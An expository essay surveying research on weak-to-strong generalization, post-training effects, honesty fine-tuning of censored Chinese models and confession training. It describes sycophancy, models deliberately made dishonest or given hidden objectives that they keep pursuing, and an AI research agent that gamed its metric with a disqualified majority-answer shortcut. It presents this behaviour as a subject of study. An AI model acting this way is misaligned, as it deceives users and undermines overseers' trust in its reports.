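The student copies the part of the supervisor's error that follows patterns it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5 and differ only in whether the larger part of that error follows such a pattern. The student's error is 6 when it does and 3 when it doesn't. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same in a separate linear setting, where the student inherits errors one-for-one within the patterns it has learned and filters out noise outside them.

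This suggests a drawback to using a more capable student. It would make fewer errors when trained on true labels, but it could also represent more of its supervisor's mistakes. A large language model can represent the belief that a supplement works, since it was trained on many papers that say so. But Li and Cai's results come from linear students and synthetic data, so they don't show how often the effect matters in practice.

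A change in the mix of questions can make patterned errors worse. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of a classifier that learns to recognise cows mostly from pictures of cows in pastures. In their theory, a student with enough labels always improves on its supervisor if unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in both models' training data. If the shares differ, the improvement tends to shrink with the square of the difference, so a difference of 40 percentage points counts 16 times as much as one of 10. The improvement can vanish even with unlimited labels. Raters who learned to judge treatments from well-tested drugs, and who then label mostly poorly tested supplements, might cause the same problem.

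Even so, some patterned errors are tolerable. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites evidence that models can learn the right categories when wrong labels outnumber correct ones, and when the errors favour easily confused categories, although they need more data. On a yes-or-no question, models presumably can't learn the right answers once most labels are wrong.

Random errors can also do more harm than patterned ones when there are few examples. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Llama models did better with examples labelled according to a model's own judgments than with equally accurate examples that contained random errors. But *SIMIT* (2026) warns that errors on questions the model already gets wrong reinforce its mistakes as training continues. These findings are compatible because labels that share a model's mistakes leave most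 of its knowledge intact but can't correct those mistakes. If the model and its raters have both accepted the papers' conclusion about the supplement, the labels would only strengthen the model's belief in it.

### What longer training does

With unlimited training data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor and have a PGR of 0%. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. The fall therefore can't have come from memorizing repeated examples. The student had apparently begun to copy the supervisor's errors.

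When Burns and colleagues put all the label errors on the longest questions, the student copied them much faster than it copied a weak model's ordinary mistakes. When the errors were random, the student's accuracy often improved throughout training.

On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment added about 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that moment required the true labels. Using agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop lost about 10 of those points.

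Oh and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in their artificial images. With 20,000 examples, the student at first gave the right answer even for training images with wrong labels. Further training made it fit those labels too, and its accuracy fell to about the supervisor's level. But with 2,000 examples, the student fitted every label and still beat its supervisor, so fitting wrong labels is not always harmful. On altered images of handwritten digits, the average gain was 2.4 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 0.7 with 2,500, but the results varied enough between runs that this difference is only suggestive.

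*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and recommends against excessive training. This fits the prediction that a model copies learnable errors more as training continues.

Developers can remove doubtful labels instead of stopping training early, but *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that simply filtering out wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so that the student does badly on hard ones. In the supplement example, developers who dropped every question on which raters disagreed would lose the questions on which the model might know better than the raters.

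### Small models and human raters

A small model's mistakes are probably harder for a student to copy than a misconception many people share, because language models learn from human writing and only incidentally from small models' outputs. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore be too optimistic. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) notes that errors in weak supervision tend to come from faulty reasoning or social biases, which makes them systematic.

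"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, so that the student could copy it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%. A shared human misconception probably lies between this case and the ordinary experiments, because the model would have to predict the raters' opinion instead of reading it in the question, but has already seen that opinion in many documents.

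Raters and models may also have too much in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and attributed the students' gains to knowledge that the student and supervisor did not share. Such differences in knowledge are how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a 70% accurate supervisor and reach 75%. But people who rate answers about the supplement have often relied on the same papers as the model. Researchers also trained the weak supervisors on true labels, an advantage these raters lack.

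The experimenters' access to true labels is an even larger difference. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors' labels and the resulting students are identical, but the truth differs. A student trained by the first supervisor is better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. No method that uses only the labels can distinguish the two situations, even with unlimited data. Adding raters does not help if they all make the same mistake, because their disagreements reveal only the errors they do not share. A fairly small number of true labels can be enough in this linear setting, since they only have to determine the few things that the weak labels do not.

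More recent results also depend on true labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine AI agents look for better training methods for small Qwen models. On a test of preferences between chat replies, the agents reached a PGR of 97%, while two human researchers had reached 23% after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that used those labels to return a PGR. True labels therefore guided the choice of method, even though the student did not train on them.

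Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method achieved 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the second-best made the coding results worse. A trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced no statistically significant improvement, although the researchers tried only one method and a simple way of scoring. On the mathematics task, one agent found that it could ignore the supervisor and choose the most common answer to each problem, a shortcut the researchers disqualified.

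PGR compares only answers, so it can't show whether copying an error has changed the model's latent estimate. A closer test of honesty fine-tuning would train a model on people's mistaken labels about a belief that later evidence has refuted, and measure its latent estimate before and after training.

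## What does post-training change inside the model?

Researchers have compared models before and after ordinary post-training, though mostly on undisputed facts. If post-training only brought out estimates a model already had, its answers would change much more than its internal record of what is true. But seeing that pattern wouldn't prove that training had only brought out existing estimates, because training might also install a new belief with little internal change.

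### Where a model keeps its facts

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with two post-trained versions. One had only had fine-tuning on example answers, while the other was Meta's finished "Instruct" model. Their main tool was activation patching, which replaces part of a model's computation on one sentence with the matching part from another. It takes three runs:

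1. The model reads a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and judges whether it is true. The researchers save the activations at every word and layer.
2. The model judges a false statement that differs only in its subject, "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. The model reads the false statement again, but this time the researchers overwrite the activations at one word and one layer with those from the true statement.

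Suppose the model normally gives odds of 9 to 1 that the Seattle statement is false. If overwriting the activations at "Seattle" in an early layer changes the odds to 5 to 1 that it is true, and overwriting those at "city" changes nothing, then the model's knowledge about the statement enters the computation at "Seattle". Repeating the third run for every word and layer maps where the model uses the fact.

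Post-training hardly changed these maps. Across seven sets of statements, one of which consisted of facts from the fine-tuning data, the base model's map correlated at about 0.98 to 0.998 with the map of either post-trained version. Mistral 7B gave similar results, except in one test where the fine-tuned version labeled most false statements as true and patching located nothing.

The correlations probably make the maps look more alike than they are. Du and colleagues set the weaker half of each map's scale to zero before comparing, so the many places with little influence match automatically. Some places still differed by up to half the scale. Even where the maps match, the content stored there may have changed. If post-training raised a model's estimate for the supplement from 0.3 to 0.7, the model could store the new estimate in the same place as the old one.

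When Du and colleagues patched the base model's activations into a post-trained model, its answers almost always shifted as expected. Patching the post-trained model's activations into the base model often failed. A post-trained model can therefore still use what the base model learned, but it also has representations that the base model cannot use. These might contain new facts or just the old facts in a new form.

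### Whether truth stays readable

Du and colleagues also built a truth probe for each model. On the finished Llama, the base model's probe was about as accurate as the finished model's own. It correctly classified 95.9% of statements about cities and 80.9% of statements about general scientific facts, compared with 94.7% and 82.5% for the finished model's probe. Adding the base model's truth direction to the finished model's activations also flipped its answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively as adding the finished model's own direction.

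The method can detect changes from post-training, as it did with refusal. The post-trained Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing the "refusal direction" found in that model cut this to 1%, but removing the direction found in the base model only cut it to 95%. Post-training apparently built a new mechanism for refusing while keeping the old one for judging truth.

Much of the truth signal forms before raters score any answers. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) follows OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from many stages of training. In the smaller model, a truth probe's error fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 in the released base model. Post-training lowered the error further, regardless of how many labelled examples the probe was trained on.

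A model's reports can also change when a probe's reading does not. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a model's recall of information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, while the accuracy of a probe for the same information showed no trend. In a related model, fine-tuning on example answers reduced recall failures from 194 to 58 in 400 tries and raised probe accuracy from 79% to 95%. These experiments concern the models' use of a prompt rather than their stored beliefs, but they show that a model's reports and the information a probe can read can change separately or together.

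The main weakness of this evidence for surfacing is the choice of statements. Du and colleagues deliberately used simple, unambiguous ones, such as "The otter is a mammal", on which the corpus, the raters and the truth all agree. The surviving direction might therefore track any of the three. Testing facts from the fine-tuning data does not help, because the labels in that data agreed with what the base model had already learned. If the labels had said that otters are fish, the truth direction might have survived while the otter statement moved to the false side.

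### Admitting ignorance

After fine-tuning, a model can stop declining unanswerable questions yet still distinguish them internally from answerable ones. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from the finished Llama 3.1 8B, which had already learned to decline some questions, and fine-tuned it on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The model then often made up answers to questions that have none. But a probe trained on the model before this fine-tuning still separated answerable from unanswerable questions afterwards, without retraining.

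The admissions also came back quickly. When Shi and colleagues trained the model on examples of "I don't know", its honesty scores recovered substantially within 60 updates to the weights. They then designed a repair that needs no further training:

- It looks for neurons that matter a lot for admitting ignorance and little for the new task, in the layers that fine-tuning changed most.
- It resets those neurons to their earlier values.
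- It adds a small correction so that they work with the neurons it left alone.

The repair used 256 examples and changed about 20% of the model's parameters. The average F1 score on five tests of whether a model recognises unanswerable questions rose from 52% to 73%, while accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed (30.7% before and 30.3% after). Shi and colleagues estimate that the repair recovered only about a third of the lost honesty overall. Resetting randomly chosen neurons and adding the correction gave a score of 65%, which suggests that the ability to admit ignorance does not depend on a few particular neurons.

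This is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning had suppressed the admissions and that a repair could restore them. It is less clear that the probe detected the limits of the model's knowledge. Its test questions rest on false premises, so it might have detected only that a question was odd. The question about the supplement is ordinary, and a model can be wrong about it without any sign that it lacks an answer.

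### Which facts a model learns first

A model learns facts faster if it could already produce them occasionally. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the codes of 800 medical terms from a standard catalogue, such as HP:0001251 for "ataxia". Before training, they asked for each code 50 times and counted a term as having a latent trace if at least one answer was right. They then trained the model for 20 passes through the data and recorded when it first gave each code as its most probable answer.

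| | Terms with a latent trace | Terms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a code | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Fastest rate of learning | 21.1% of terms per epoch, at epoch 2 | 9.7% per epoch, at epoch 4 |
| Learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |

Stronger traces helped more. The model needed an average of one epoch to learn terms that it had already got right in at least 10% of samples. The difference remained after Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi allowed for how often each term and code appear in the medical literature.

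The loss formula suggests why. If a model produces the right code once in 50 tries, the loss on the label is log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits, and training only has to raise the probability of an answer the model already gives occasionally. If the model has to guess among the catalogue's 18,961 entries, the loss is 14.2 bits, and training has to supply the answer.

Early gains in fine-tuning may therefore come mostly from surfacing what the model already knows, and later ones mostly from installing new information. A code is arbitrary, so a model that has never learned it can only get it from the labels. Honesty fine-tuning is often short, which would favour surfacing if this is right. But the two are hard to tell apart, because a model that gives the right code in 1% of tries would still never give it in 50 samples about 61% of the time.

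Fast learning also shows only that an answer was already available to the model, not that it was the model's own estimate. In about 71% of samples, a base model that follows the papers would say that the supplement works, and otherwise that it doesn't. Both answers are already well represented in the model, so it would probably learn to give either one almost at once. If the raters favoured "it works", training could quickly increase agreement with them by bringing out the corpus consensus, without changing the model's own estimate of 0.3.

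Training on some facts rarely corrected the model's answers on others. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from a second catalogue and tested it on terms they had left out. Of 379 left-out terms that the model had got wrong before training, it got 22 right at some point, mainly those with a latent trace. But of the 43 terms in this catalogue that it had got right before training, it got 24 wrong at some point, and the losses came faster among terms left out of training. These counts include answers that changed for only one epoch, so they probably overstate lasting gains and losses. Still, fine-tuning seems to disturb knowledge outside the training data at least as readily as it brings it out.

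### Agreeing with the user

Language models often abandon a correct answer when a user states a wrong one, which is called sycophancy. Post-training could create this behavior or strengthen what text prediction had already produced. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice science questions that it answered correctly. On 32.8% of these questions, at least one wrong opinion from the user changed the model's answer.

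Chen and colleagues patched the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They found that a few heads in the earlier layers carry the user's opinion to the point where the model is about to answer, and heads in later layers then retrieve the answer. On questions where the model had given in to the user, replacing the outputs of just four early heads with those from a run without the opinion reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

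Both groups of heads already exist in the base model. The base and finished models share seven of their ten most influential early heads and nine of their ten most influential late heads. The finished model's ten strongest late heads had an average effect of 0.118 in that model and 0.117 in the base model, where an effect of 1 would mean that a head fully accounts for the changed answer. Its ten strongest early heads averaged 0.116 in the finished model and 0.051 in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to have left the retrieval of answers alone while more than doubling the influence of the opinion.

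The doubling is probably an overestimate, because Chen and colleagues picked the ten heads with the largest effects after post-training. Across all the early heads, the effects grew by about a third. Chen and colleagues also gave the two models the questions in different formats, because only the finished one has a chat format, and this may explain some of the difference. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

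A base model would plausibly have such heads, because a document that states the answer is B will probably give B again the next time it mentions the answer. Post-training could turn this tendency to keep text consistent into deference to users, particularly if reward models reward agreement, as Shapira and colleagues found they often do. But a model that imitates its raters would have to recall their opinion from memory instead of reading it in the prompt, and these heads might not be involved in that.

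### The loss of calibration

Post-training changes how confident models are. In the best-known early case, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits post-training with better factuality scores but also reports that it made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a general pattern, in which instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from ratings harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

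In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested the pattern in more than 650 experiments. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version fine-tuned only on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but calibration worsened after training on preferences.

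Their explanation starts from the loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time. Its average loss on whether its answer is right is about 1.00 bits, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce this to 0.97. Training on text prediction should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict which answer it is likely to give. A reward for correct answers has no such effect. Like preference ratings, it is highest when the model always gives its best answer, so confidence by this measure rises to 100%.

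Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured the damage on 22,267 factual questions. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and a near-certain error is a wrong answer given with at least 0.95 confidence.

| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
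|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in near-certain errors to changes in the models' weights, but their control suggests otherwise. When they gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, but this increase was only 15% to 51% of the one they saw with the chat format. Their measure may also overstate the models' confidence. It is the geometric average of the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so if nine words of a ten-word answer are certain and the name that matters has a probability of 0.6, the answer scores 0.95.

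Changes to the weights still matter. When Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on preferences for ten epochs, its calibration error rose from 0.282 after the first epoch to 0.410, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. They also probed the middle layers of models that gave wrong answers with near-certainty, and found no sign of the correct answers there. In these cases, post-training had apparently increased the models' confidence in guesses rather than suppressing correct answers they still represented internally.

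Training can make a model overconfident even when no rater holds a mistaken belief. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers also makes models more overconfident. The cause seems to be that the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, regardless of how much doubt the model expresses. A loss of calibration is therefore poor evidence that training has taught the model someone else's beliefs, even though it moves the reported probability away from the model's earlier estimate.

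Developers can reverse much of the miscalibration that post-training causes. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a post-trained model's confidence using a base model's. On medical questions, it reduced the calibration error of one version of Llama 3.1 8B from 25.2% to 5.4%. It also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o using a small base model from Google, so the correction doesn't have to come from anything that survives inside the post-trained model. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers after reinforcement learning reduced the average calibration error to 0.034. Asking a model how confident it is can help too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the confidence post-trained models state in words is better calibrated than their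 output probabilities, though still often too high.

Restoring the base model's calibration would not necessarily recover the estimate of 0.3 for the supplement. The answers to trivia questions in text are nearly always true, so a model calibrated to the text is also calibrated to the truth. But a base model that correctly predicts that 71% of papers report a benefit would still be badly wrong about the supplement itself.

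## Does honesty training on unrelated subjects bring out suppressed facts?

The before-and-after comparisons mostly used facts that nobody had trained the models to hide. A harder test uses facts that a developer has trained a model to deny. If honesty fine-tuning on other subjects then leads the model to state those facts, the model can't have learned them from the fine-tuning data.

The censored Chinese models mentioned earlier make this test possible.

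### Building the test

Casademunt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 censored subjects, such as the Great Leap Forward and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. A Chinese model, Qwen3-32B, answered each question five times, and another model scored the answers for accuracy. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest scores and used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. A refusal scored 50 out of 100 and a falsehood close to 0, so the test consists mainly of questions that Qwen answers falsely rather than refuses to answer.

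To build a list of correct facts, they then sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that answers freely on these subjects, and split the answers into single facts. They kept a fact if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and Google's Gemini 3 Flash confirmed it. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen protests, the facts included candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the image of Tank Man. The full list has more than 1,500 facts, about 17 per question.

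Each tested model answered every question ten times. A fact counts as revealed if more answers state it correctly than contradict it. For example, a fact counts as revealed if two answers state it correctly, one contradicts it and seven leave it out.

The honesty training used conversations on unrelated subjects. In one, the model has instructions to coach a language student purely for test scores and to conceal this. After the model has replied to a question about passing an English exam, the user asks, "Was your previous response fully honest and unbiased?" The model then assesses its own reply. Casademunt and colleagues trained the model only on this assessment, whereas Li and colleagues also trained theirs on the first reply. Qwen3-32B generated the answers, so the facts could not have entered the training data from a Western model.

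The censored subjects did influence the choice of training data, because Casademunt and colleagues tried several sets of conversations and picked the one that worked best on the ten tuning questions, which were about those subjects.

### What the training brought out

| | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, before | After | Qwen3-32B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts revealed over ten answers | 26% | 73% | 69% | 77% |
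| Facts contradicted over ten answers | 44% | 20% | 22% | 17% |
| Facts never mentioned | 30% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| Facts mentioned in a single answer, on average | 14% | 52% | 45% | 55% |
| Single answers that contradict at least one fact | 45% | 37% | 37% | 33% |

The smaller model improved greatly. Its refusal rate fell from 18% to 1%, but this explains little of the improvement. Even if its refusals before training mentioned no facts, its other answers would have mentioned only about 17% of the facts.

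The gain for the larger model was about 8 percentage points, but each figure has a standard error of more than 3 points, so some of the gain could be due to chance. Several other methods that Casademunt and colleagues tried brought out more facts from this model than honesty fine-tuning did.

Neither model became reliable after training. More than a third of the smaller model's answers still contradicted at least one fact, although an answer that states more facts has more chances to get one wrong.

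Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the facts must have come from inside the models. This is hard to dispute, because a model can't work out what a statue in Tiananmen Square was called from a conversation about an English exam. Without honesty training, the models could also recognise many of their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed them their own answers as if another model had written them, the larger model sorted true from false with a balanced accuracy of 86%, and the smaller one with 83%. The models evidently sometimes said things about these subjects that their internal computation didn't support.

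### From one consensus to another

An answer counted as correct in this test if it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini. That is a sensible standard for events that journalists and historians have documented at length. But it means that honesty fine-tuning moved the models from the Chinese government's account to another widely held one, which presumably appeared many times in their training text. A model that reported its own estimate would have scored about the same as one that reported the consensus in its training text.

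As with the tests that rely on Wikidata, a model could not score higher by being more accurate than the reference. Suppose a government had ordered developers to make their models deny that the supplement works. GPT-4.1-mini was trained on the same favourable papers that everyone else has read, so the list of reference facts might well include "the supplement improves memory". If honesty fine-tuning then led a censored model to say that the supplement works, the test would count this as a success, even though the model had replaced a true answer with a false one and still had not stated its latent estimate of 0.3.

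A model that imitates its raters could also give the same account of Tiananmen as GPT-4.1-mini, because it has read what the writers of honesty examples believe. Comparing the fine-tuned models with Qwen's base models would show whether the training had returned them to roughly what they predicted before anyone censored them.

### Wearing away the censorship

Casademunt and colleagues also raise the possibility that fine-tuning simply undoes the censorship training and that honesty has little to do with it. As a control, they fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a standard set of everyday requests and answers, such as a request to summarize Odysseus's journey home. Although this data wasn't designed to encourage honesty, it also made the models more truthful about the censored subjects, but less so than the honesty data did.

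They then kept Alpaca's questions but replaced the answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model, and the benefit disappeared. The paper's main text reports that honesty scores fell, while its appendix describes them as close to those of the untrained models.

If any further training could reduce censorship, training on DeepSeek's answers to the same questions should have helped too. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's original answers, which came from a Western model, might lead a Chinese model to adopt non-Chinese values. This could happen even though none of the answers states those values. A model might associate the style of a summary of the *Odyssey* with Western assistants, and then answer questions about Tiananmen as those assistants would.

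Another possible explanation is that the two sets of answers changed the model's weights by different amounts. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, published alongside Basani, Tan and Li's work, suggests that a model's weights have to change considerably to fit Alpaca's answers, and that answers in the model's own style might disturb its earlier training less. DeepSeek's answers may be closer to Qwen's style, in which case they would have removed less of the censorship.

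Neither explanation fits the honesty data well. Honesty examples written by the Qwen models generally worked better than ones written by Anthropic's Claude. One would expect the opposite if the models were picking up a Western outlook. Training on text that a Qwen model generated should also require only small changes to the weights. So the honest content of the examples probably contributed. The evidence is thin, however, because Casademunt and colleagues compared the data sets on only the ten tuning questions.

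A better control would keep the format and the author of the honesty data but make the answers false. The blog-author experiment described earlier comes close. Training on true conclusions and training on false ones each cut official Chinese framing by about 14 percentage points. For one pair of trained models, the false conclusions were Qwen 2.5 32B's own mistakes on 29% of 400 blog posts. For the other pair, the researchers used the 284 correct transcripts and reversed only the final answer in the false version.

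The models trained on false conclusions also evaded the censorship questions no more often than those trained on true ones. Training a model to write "male" after an argument that the author is female does not teach it honesty, so the drop in evasion must have another cause. The fine-tuning may have damaged the censorship training. But every example also required the model to commit to an answer it would normally avoid giving, and that habit may have carried over to the political questions.

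The content of the labels did seem to matter in one extreme case. The researchers selected 34 persuasive but false conclusions for which a probe could recover the author's true gender 74% of the time. Training on these increased official framing, which none of the other versions did. But the data set is very small, and random guessing would have been right half the time.

Subtracting the 14 points from the gains in the table would be a mistake, because that figure measures framing instead of facts and comes from an older model. It does show that a study can find a sizeable improvement on censored subjects even when its training has nothing to do with honesty.

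Whether the training taught honesty or wore away censorship, the models stated facts that they already held, which counts as surfacing. But the cause matters for subjects that nobody has trained the model to suppress. If honesty fine-tuning teaches a model to report its own estimate, it should also change an answer about the supplement that the model learned from the papers, but if it only removes a habit of suppression, that answer will stay the same.

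### Models trained to be dishonest

According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, Anthropic compared honesty methods in 2025 on 32 models that had been made dishonest on purpose. The best single method was fine-tuning on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception. It raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, although the training examples were unrelated to the test settings. Adding certain prompts raised the rate to 65%. More elaborate methods, such as adjusting the model's activations, did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

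These models have an advantage over the censored ones because the researchers know exactly what each model is hiding, so they don't need to take a list of facts from another model. But Casademunt and colleagues object that deliberately implanted dishonesty may differ from dishonesty that arises in ordinary development, and may be confined to a narrow part of the model's behaviour.

Evidence that honesty training works may also be fragile. Basani and colleagues studied models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret instruction, such as one hidden in code in the user's message. They warn that fine-tuning such a model to confess may erase the deceptive behaviour, "leading to an illusion of success". A model that no longer follows secret instructions can truthfully deny following any, so an evaluator who saw only its answers might wrongly conclude that the training had made it honest.

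Some models may have had no hidden belief to bring out. *Did you lie* attributes the weak evidence of such beliefs in most of these models to their makers' checks, which confirmed that the false statements appeared but not that the model consistently believed something else. If a model has only memorised a false sentence, honesty fine-tuning may replace it with a true one without bringing out any estimate.

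Anthropic's average therefore doesn't show how often the models reported something they had believed all along. The censored models are better evidence on this, because they could recognise their own false answers before any honesty training.

### The side effects of confession training

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 tasks with a hidden objective, then asked it whether it had one. Confession training raised its F1 score for identifying the cases with a hidden objective from 0 to an almost perfect 0.98. After training, open-ended questioning also drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, up from none.

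*AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that the training did not stop the model from pursuing the hidden objective. The training changed only what the model reported, which is close to a literal case of bringing out a suppressed fact. But the objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat what it had just read, without estimating anything uncertain.

Confession training also made models much less accurate in their ordinary answers, because it trains them on false first replies. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested this with factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly. The model from *Spilling the Beans* got 43% of them wrong, and a new model trained in a similar way got 48% wrong. GPT-4.1 without confession training got 9% wrong when they asked it again, presumably because its answers vary between attempts.

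Both error rates are close to 50%, the share of first replies in training that were false. The models apparently learned to give false answers at about that rate, as well as to admit to them. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the method is suitable only for auditing a model, not for training one that people will use.

Chaurasia and colleagues report that confession training is ineffective unless the model is also taught to lie. This is probably because GPT-4.1 already admits to wrong answers readily when its instructions don't tell it to defend them, so it learns little from examples of such admissions. Casademunt and colleagues did not have to train their models to lie, because many of their conversations already contained instructions to deceive, and an untrained model given those instructions might well have denied being dishonest.

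As another remedy, Chaurasia and colleagues had the model confess to its own mistakes. They asked GPT-4.1 a large set of exam questions ten times each and kept the questions it answered correctly between 40% and 80% of the time. They then trained two versions on the same questions. The false replies used to train one version were wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had given, while those used for the other were wrong answers it never gave.

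The version trained on its own mistakes kept most of its accuracy, missing only 11% of the factual questions, but lost most of the honesty the method was supposed to produce. In one test, the researchers presented a right or wrong answer as the model's own, told it to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. The version trained on answers that GPT-4.1 never gave called wrong answers false 48 percentage points more often than right ones. For the version trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, about the same as for the untrained model. The gap between the two trained versions was wider when they played a tutor with a secret goal, such as obtaining the student's email address.

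The two versions may have learned different things about their own beliefs. GPT-4.1 presumably considers an answer false if it never gives that answer, so it is reporting its own estimate when it calls the answer false. But it may believe a mistake that it often makes. If so, training it to call that answer false teaches it to follow the answer key over its own estimate, which is closer to giving it a new belief than to bringing out one it already had.

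Chaurasia and colleagues tested part of this idea. They trained one version of the model on mistakes it made occasionally, with an average probability of 0.13, and another on mistakes it made often, with an average of 0.65. If belief were the problem, the first version should have become more honest on other tasks. The two revealed hidden goals about equally well, and both did much worse than the version trained on answers that GPT-4.1 never gave. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the model assigns some probability even to mistakes it makes occasionally.

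Chaurasia and colleagues also considered whether the model had learned only to reject whatever it said. Both versions rejected 89% of wrong answers that GPT-4.1 would never have given. When the wrong answer was one GPT-4.1 tended to give, the version trained on its own mistakes rejected it 47% of the time and the other version 27%. So the model that was more willing to take back its own answers was less honest about hidden goals. The researchers suggest that a habit of making reports that fit the model's own beliefs may carry over to new tasks, rather than the act of confessing. That would support the view that honesty training brings out a model's own estimate, but they offer it only as a hypothesis. They tested a single model, mostly with one training run per version, and could not examine its activations.

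The censored models also show that a model can become more willing to confess without getting better at recognising what is false. Casademunt and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models answers from the versions without honesty training and asked whether the last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased. The smaller model improved, confessing to 76% of the false answers, up from 21%, while still confessing to about half of the truthful ones. The larger model confessed to 77% of the false answers, almost exactly as before, but its confessions to truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%. If a user challenged it, a model like this would probably take back "the supplement works", but more often than not it would also take back "the supplement does not work".

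## Do the beliefs of annotators and specification writers end up in the model's answers?

The censorship tests took their list of correct facts from another model's answers. Every data set for honesty training depends on some authority of this kind, because someone has to decide which answers are true before anyone can reward them.

### Who decides what counts as true

Lin and colleagues wrote the questions and reference answers in TruthfulQA and gave a source for each question, such as a Wikipedia page. They count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even though astrologers would accept it. They compare their standard to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia. This standard works well for questions about smashed mirrors, but not for the question about the supplement, because there the problem is in the scientific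 articles themselves.

To check their labels, Lin and colleagues showed an outside researcher 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The researcher disagreed with 7 of the labels. A second outsider answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They suspect that some of these discrepancies were the outsiders' mistakes. But this kind of check can only find errors where the outsider and the researchers disagree. If both had read the favourable papers on the supplement, both would have said that it works.

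Lin and colleagues graded the models' answers themselves, using a written procedure meant to keep evaluators consistent. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to do the grading, using about 6,900 of their reference answers and 15,500 graded answers from models. The verdicts of this "GPT-judge" matched the human ones 90–96% of the time on models left out of its training data. A developer who used it to reward truthful answers would be training a model on three researchers' judgments.

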